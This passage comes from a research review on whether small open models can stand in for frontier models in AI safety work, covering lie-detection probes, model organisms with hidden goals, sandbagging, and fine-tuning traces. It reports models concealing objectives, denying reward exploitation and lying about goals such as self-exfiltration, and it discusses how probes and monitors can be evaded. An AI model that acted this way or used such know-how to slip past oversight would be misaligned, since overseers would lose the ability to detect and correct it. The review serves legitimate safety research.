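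Of the two larger causes, the evidence so far favours post-training over size. Preference training and removing one refusal direction each changed the result within a single model, but no comparison between model sizes holds training constant. Frontier scale may still make detection more reliable or concepts easier to name.

A researcher who tested the 32-billion-parameter Qwen only by reading its replies would have reported that the effect exists only in frontier models. Most of what Lindsey found has some counterpart in open models, but they either detect an injected concept without naming it correctly or carry a signal that fades before the last layer. A negative result from a smaller model therefore means little until researchers have looked at its activations, tried several prompts and layers, and scored each part of the behaviour separately.

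## The case for and against small models as stand-ins in safety research

Unlike the work on introspection, most research on activations draws conclusions about frontier models from a small open model. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, describe two ways such an inference can fail. A careful experiment on a small model can give a true result that doesn't extend to a large one, which is a failure of *external validity*. A shortcut can also change what the experiment measures, which is a failure of *construct validity*. For example, researchers who study whether models leak private data often fine-tune a finished model on that data for several passes. In pretraining, a model usually sees each text only once, so these experiments overestimate leakage. Giving a model organism its hidden goal through fine-tuning instead of ordinary training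 is a similar shortcut, whatever the model's size.

### Open, cheap and repeatable

In *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose a law requiring any company that releases a frontier model to also release a small copy of it. The copy would have 0.5–5% of the large model's parameters, train on the same data, and learn to imitate the large model's outputs (*distillation*). They estimate that an 8-billion-parameter copy would cost about $93,000. Such copies would address a major objection to small open models, which is that they usually differ from frontier models in training as well as size.

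The proposal assumes that safety methods carry over from the copy to the original. The steering experiments that Upadhyay and colleagues cite used models with at most 8 billion parameters. Armstrong and colleagues, and Vitenko, have since transferred directions for refusing requests and double-checking work to models with 70 and 235 billion parameters, but not directions for lying.

Distillation might also hide what outsiders want to find, because a copy can behave like the original without having the same internal signs. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, gave 1-billion-parameter models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and then trained other models to imitate them. The imitators showed the quirks about as often. But an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations,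 identified the quirks in 16.3% of cases for the imitators, compared with 41.1% for models trained on the quirks directly. Each imitator had a different design from its teacher, so the drop might be smaller for the copies that Upadhyay and colleagues want.

The forum post *Omniscaling to MNIST* argues more modestly that a good method should work at every scale, so researchers should try it first on MNIST, an easy set of images of handwritten digits. The post's author can train 256 MNIST classifiers in 15 seconds on one GPU. In one experiment, two colleagues took a classifier that knew all ten digits and trained it to give almost the same outputs as one that had never seen eight of them. It then relearned the eight digits much more easily than the other classifier learned them. This counterexample, though from a tiny network, is enough to refute the general claim that a network has forgotten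 something once its outputs look right. The team later found essentially the same thing in language models.

The author admits that some good methods don't work at every scale and some important properties appear only in large models. A commenter adds that MNIST is so easy that many good ideas will fail on it. A toy experiment is therefore better for refuting a general claim than for rejecting a method.

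Small models also let researchers repeat an experiment and control every part of it. Szablewski and colleagues trained 157 models, which nobody could afford at frontier size. They retrained some with the examples in three different orders and got nearly the same results, so the differences they found between training methods were probably not due to chance. Because OLMo's training data is public, they could also put a quirk into the model's original preference training instead of adding it afterwards.

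Anyone can check work on open models. For example, Cooney and colleagues found the mistake in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' threshold because the code was public.

*AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety work* predicts that once AI systems automate safety research, computing power will limit it more than human labour does. To save computing power, researchers might then use models even smaller, relative to the frontier, than the ones they use today.

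### Models that may lack the goal or the belief

Researchers can't study a behaviour in small models if it appears only in larger ones. Szablewski and colleagues say that their models are probably too small for sophisticated deception. *aiXamine* (2026), which scores models' answers on safety tests, found that performance levelled off at around 4 billion parameters in several model families, and suggests that smaller models lack the capacity for complex safety behaviour. It also found that post-training affects a model's safety more than size does. These findings give some support for using models slightly larger than 4 billion parameters, but scores based on answers are weak evidence about activations.

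A large model can also be a poor test case. Llama 3.3 70B is a common base for model organisms. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version, with no hidden goal added, 22 questions about its objectives and training. It falsely confessed on four (18%), for instance by claiming to have a hidden objective. Several of the 22 questions ask about innocent aims such as being helpful, where "yes" is correct, so the rate on the others is about a quarter. It also falsely confessed on 3 of 11 questions (27%) about deliberately doing badly on tests. Llama 3.1 8B falsely confessed on six of those 11, while Gemma 3 27B and both GPT-OSS models made no false confessions. Gemma is much smaller than the 70-billion-parameter Llama, so size doesn't explain the failure.

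This makes model organisms built on Llama hard to interpret. One of them had learned to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal that it did so. When asked, it denied exploiting them, as it was trained to do. But it also said it had a secret objective to take over the world, which it didn't have. If a model's answers about its own goals are this unreliable, its denial of a real goal may not be a lie.

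Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open model organisms and found that the developers of three had checked only behaviour. One of the three is a set of models that do badly on tests unless given a password, and its developers wrote that the models probably don't think of themselves as sandbagging. Organisms that hide a secret word may have learned which hints to give without representing the word as a secret. The evidence of belief was best for organisms trained to assume the user's gender, but one trained to assume a female user still assumed a male one in 23% of tests on new kinds of question.

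In Cooney and colleagues' own model organisms, the hidden belief appears in the chain of thought. This is better evidence that the model is lying, but it makes the test circular. Researchers have to detect a lie by some other method to show that it is one, so the test set excludes lies that no current method can detect. A detector could score well on every verified organism and still miss the lies that matter most.

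### What narrow fine-tuning leaves behind

A detector can also succeed too easily. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some believed false facts about baking, some had become misaligned from bad advice, and one had learned to love cats from lists of numbers. The researchers ran 10,000 random web texts through each organism and the model it came from. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference at the middle layer:

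$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( h^{\text{tuned}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{original}}_{i,j} \right)$$

The average difference reflected the fine-tuning data even though the web texts were unrelated to it. When the difference was inserted into a prompt that makes a model name the concept in an inserted vector, 20–80% of the top words were relevant to the fine-tuning data. Steering the cat-loving model with the difference made it write about cats when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

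They then gave these results to an AI agent that had to work out what each organism had learned, and compared it with agents that could only chat with the models:

| Agent's access | General topic found | Specific details found |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts only | 39% | 1% |

Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace of this kind. A method that relies on such traces to expose a model organism's hidden goal might therefore fail on a frontier model that acquired a goal during broad training.

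Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can predict them better by favouring baking-related text whatever the input. They tested this by replacing the part of each organism's activation that lies along $\bar{\delta}$ with the original model's. The organisms got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of the three models tested got better at predicting ordinary web text.

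Minder and colleagues propose mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data to weaken the traces. Adding 4,000 web texts to 40,000 texts about false facts made the traces much weaker, and with equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the topic. But the models also learned the false facts less fully, especially a 1-billion-parameter Llama. The researchers recommend using as much unrelated text as possible without losing the behaviour.

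Szablewski and colleagues found less benefit from mixing in unrelated data when they adjusted training so that every version of an organism showed its quirk about equally often. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, adding an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk harder to read in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. The improvement that Minder and colleagues saw may therefore have come partly from weaker beliefs. Putting the quirk into OLMo's original preference training worked better than adding unrelated data and produced some of the least readable organisms.

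The traces are a bigger problem for some methods than for others. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector $\delta$ to every activation. A probe $w$ then gives a lie and an honest answer from the same organism the scores

$$w \cdot (h_{\text{lie}} + \delta) \quad \text{and} \quad w \cdot (h_{\text{honest}} + \delta)$$

The difference between the two scores doesn't depend on $\delta$, so the trace can't help the probe separate them, though it could put a threshold taken from the original model in the wrong place. A method that compares the organism with the original model picks up $\delta$ directly. Real traces vary with position in the text, so they won't cancel exactly, but taking the lies and honest answers from one organism is still safer.

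### Damaged organisms

Fine-tuning can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the behaviour under study. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) tested model organisms from AuditBench, a public set of models with hidden behaviours. The organisms' training documents describe a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. Of 18,584 completions from one group of these organisms, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker, and 41% of a sample of those mentions were unrelated to the prompt. One model also failed to use its reasoning format correctly about half the time.

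One of AuditBench's developers replied that the team had deliberately trained these models without reasoning and had based its main results on other model organisms. Another commenter noted that general-knowledge scores had barely fallen, and thought the leaks were a problem for tests of auditing methods but not for studies of emergent misalignment.

A quirk can be harder to detect in a damaged model organism. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' organisms and found that the logit lens revealed the quirk more clearly in those that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). Tests on damaged organisms could therefore make an interpretability method look worse than it is. Among organisms that Wang and colleagues trained themselves, the more normal ones were easier to read for one bias and harder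 to read for another, so a developer can't correct for damage with a single adjustment.

Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend preference training over training on example answers, since it preserved more of the original model's abilities. They also recommend moving the organism's weights part of the way back:

$$W = (1 - q)\, W_{\text{original}} + q\, W_{\text{tuned}}$$

They tried this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained to prefer aggressive treatment for younger patients. At $q = 0.8$, the model showed the bias as often as before, and its medical accuracy and reasoning style moved closer to the original model's. At $q$ values of 0.6 and below, the bias became too rare.

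They advise against mixing in chat data because it changed the organisms' chains of thought in all six of their comparisons, for example by adding bulleted lists. This conflicts less with Minder and colleagues' advice than it seems to, because the medical organisms had almost no readable trace for mixing to remove. A developer can measure the trace first and add unrelated data only if there is one.

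How realistic a model organism must be depends on its purpose. Ward's *Three types of model organism* (2026) separates organisms that make a problem as hard as possible, those that show how a problem could arise in normal training, and those built directly to have a feared property. Success on a problem harder than the real one is good evidence for a safety method. But readable traces can make the problem easier instead. In *Narrow finetuning is different* (2025), Cloud and Slocum report that Slocum's models brought up their implanted false facts even in loosely related conversations, which made them too easy to audit.

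### Four uses of a small model

The post *on model organisms 1* (2026) recommends that researchers specify what they are studying: language models in general, the effect of an intervention, or models with a certain property. It also helps to specify what a small model is being used for, because what it needs to have in common with a frontier model depends on that use.

**Showing that something can happen** takes one clear case and controls that rule out a trivial explanation. The small model doesn't have to resemble a frontier model. But a commenter on Ward's post notes that model organisms can prove that a failure exists but can't rule one out. For example, training on insecure code misaligned few small models, but it did misalign GPT-4o.

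To develop a method on a small model, researchers need a model that has the property in question and some reason to think the method that works best on it will also work well on larger models. The scores don't have to carry over. Szablewski and colleagues found that even the ranking of training methods by readability sometimes changed between OLMo and Gemma models of about the same size. They recommend that benchmarks cover several behaviours, base models and training methods, and include distilled model organisms. They also recommend that developers report how often each organism shows its behaviour. A method that works well across such a range of tests is worth trying on a larger model.

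**Estimating an effect size** requires a trend that has already correctly predicted results for larger models. Scaling laws can provide such a trend for some quantities. König and colleagues cite a 67-billion-parameter model whose performance its developers predicted accurately from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. But these laws can fail when the training data changes, and experiments on small models alone can't show whether a law will hold at a larger size.

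In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) built six new datasets and trained probes on 20 models from five families, using between 32 and a million labelled examples. Scaling laws fitted to the smallest models in a family predicted probe error on the next larger model to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. That is good enough to help a company decide how many examples to label, but less reassuring for a monitor with a target error rate of 1%, because a prediction error of 0.02 is twice that rate. Predicting probe error on the next model in a family is also much easier than predicting it on a frontier model from another company.

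A safety claim about a named frontier model requires evidence from that model, though results from small models can help researchers design the tests that produce it. Cooney and colleagues consider the claim that there is less than a 5% chance that a model believes it has a goal of copying itself to outside computers. To support this claim, researchers would need to know how often their detector misses lies about this goal. They would also need to show that the model doesn't make its lies easier to detect during the test, and that the model organisms used to test the detector had as much pressure to evade it as a frontier model gets from its training.

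### From three open models to a frontier model

Suppose a lie probe misclassifies 10% of replies in a 1-billion-parameter model, 5% in a 7-billion one and 3% in a 70-billion one. A power law fitted to the first two models predicts 2.2% for the third, which is somewhat too optimistic. Extended to a trillion parameters, it predicts 0.9%. A power law fitted to the last two models predicts 1.7% at that size, almost twice as much. Outsiders can't apply either curve to most frontier models, because companies don't publish the models' sizes.

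Before relying on the probe in a frontier model, its developer would need further tests:

| Possible problem | Test |
|---|---|
| The probe responds to wording or topic | At every size, compare it with a classifier that sees only the text, and with a probe trained on shuffled labels |
| Post-training changes the signal | Test the pretrained, chat and reasoning versions of one open model |
| The best layer or threshold has moved | Retrain the probe on the frontier model, search its layers again, and set the threshold on thousands of its honest replies |
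| The lies are of a different kind | Build organisms from the frontier model by several methods, check their beliefs, and compare lies with honest replies from the same organism |
| Real conversations are longer | Test on full agent transcripts as well as short answers |
| The model learns to evade the probe | Train some organisms against it, and repeat the tests after any further training |

Researchers can do only the first two on open models. The other four require access to the frontier model, and two of those also require permission to fine-tune it. If the frontier model is closed, all four depend on its developer.

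The probe also needs to be tested on enough lies. If it catches all of 30 independent lies, its true miss rate could still be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% takes about 300 independent lies, so 300 lies from one model organism wouldn't be enough, because they aren't independent.

Now suppose the developer thinks there is a probability $p$ of 20% that the model has a hidden goal and would lie about it. The developer asks the model, it denies having such a goal, and the probe flags nothing. If the probe catches a share $t$ of lies and flags a share $f$ of honest answers, the remaining probability of a hidden goal is

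$$\frac{p(1-t)}{p(1-t) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

With $f$ at 1%, the probe has to catch at least 79% of such lies to bring the probability below 5%. The probability falls to 2.5% if the probe catches 90% of them, but is still 13% if it catches only 40%. A developer who measured 90% on a small model, but whose probe catches 40% of lies in the frontier model, would report about a fifth of the real risk. Asking the question again would help only if the probe's misses were independent, and a probe that misses a lie once will probably miss it again.
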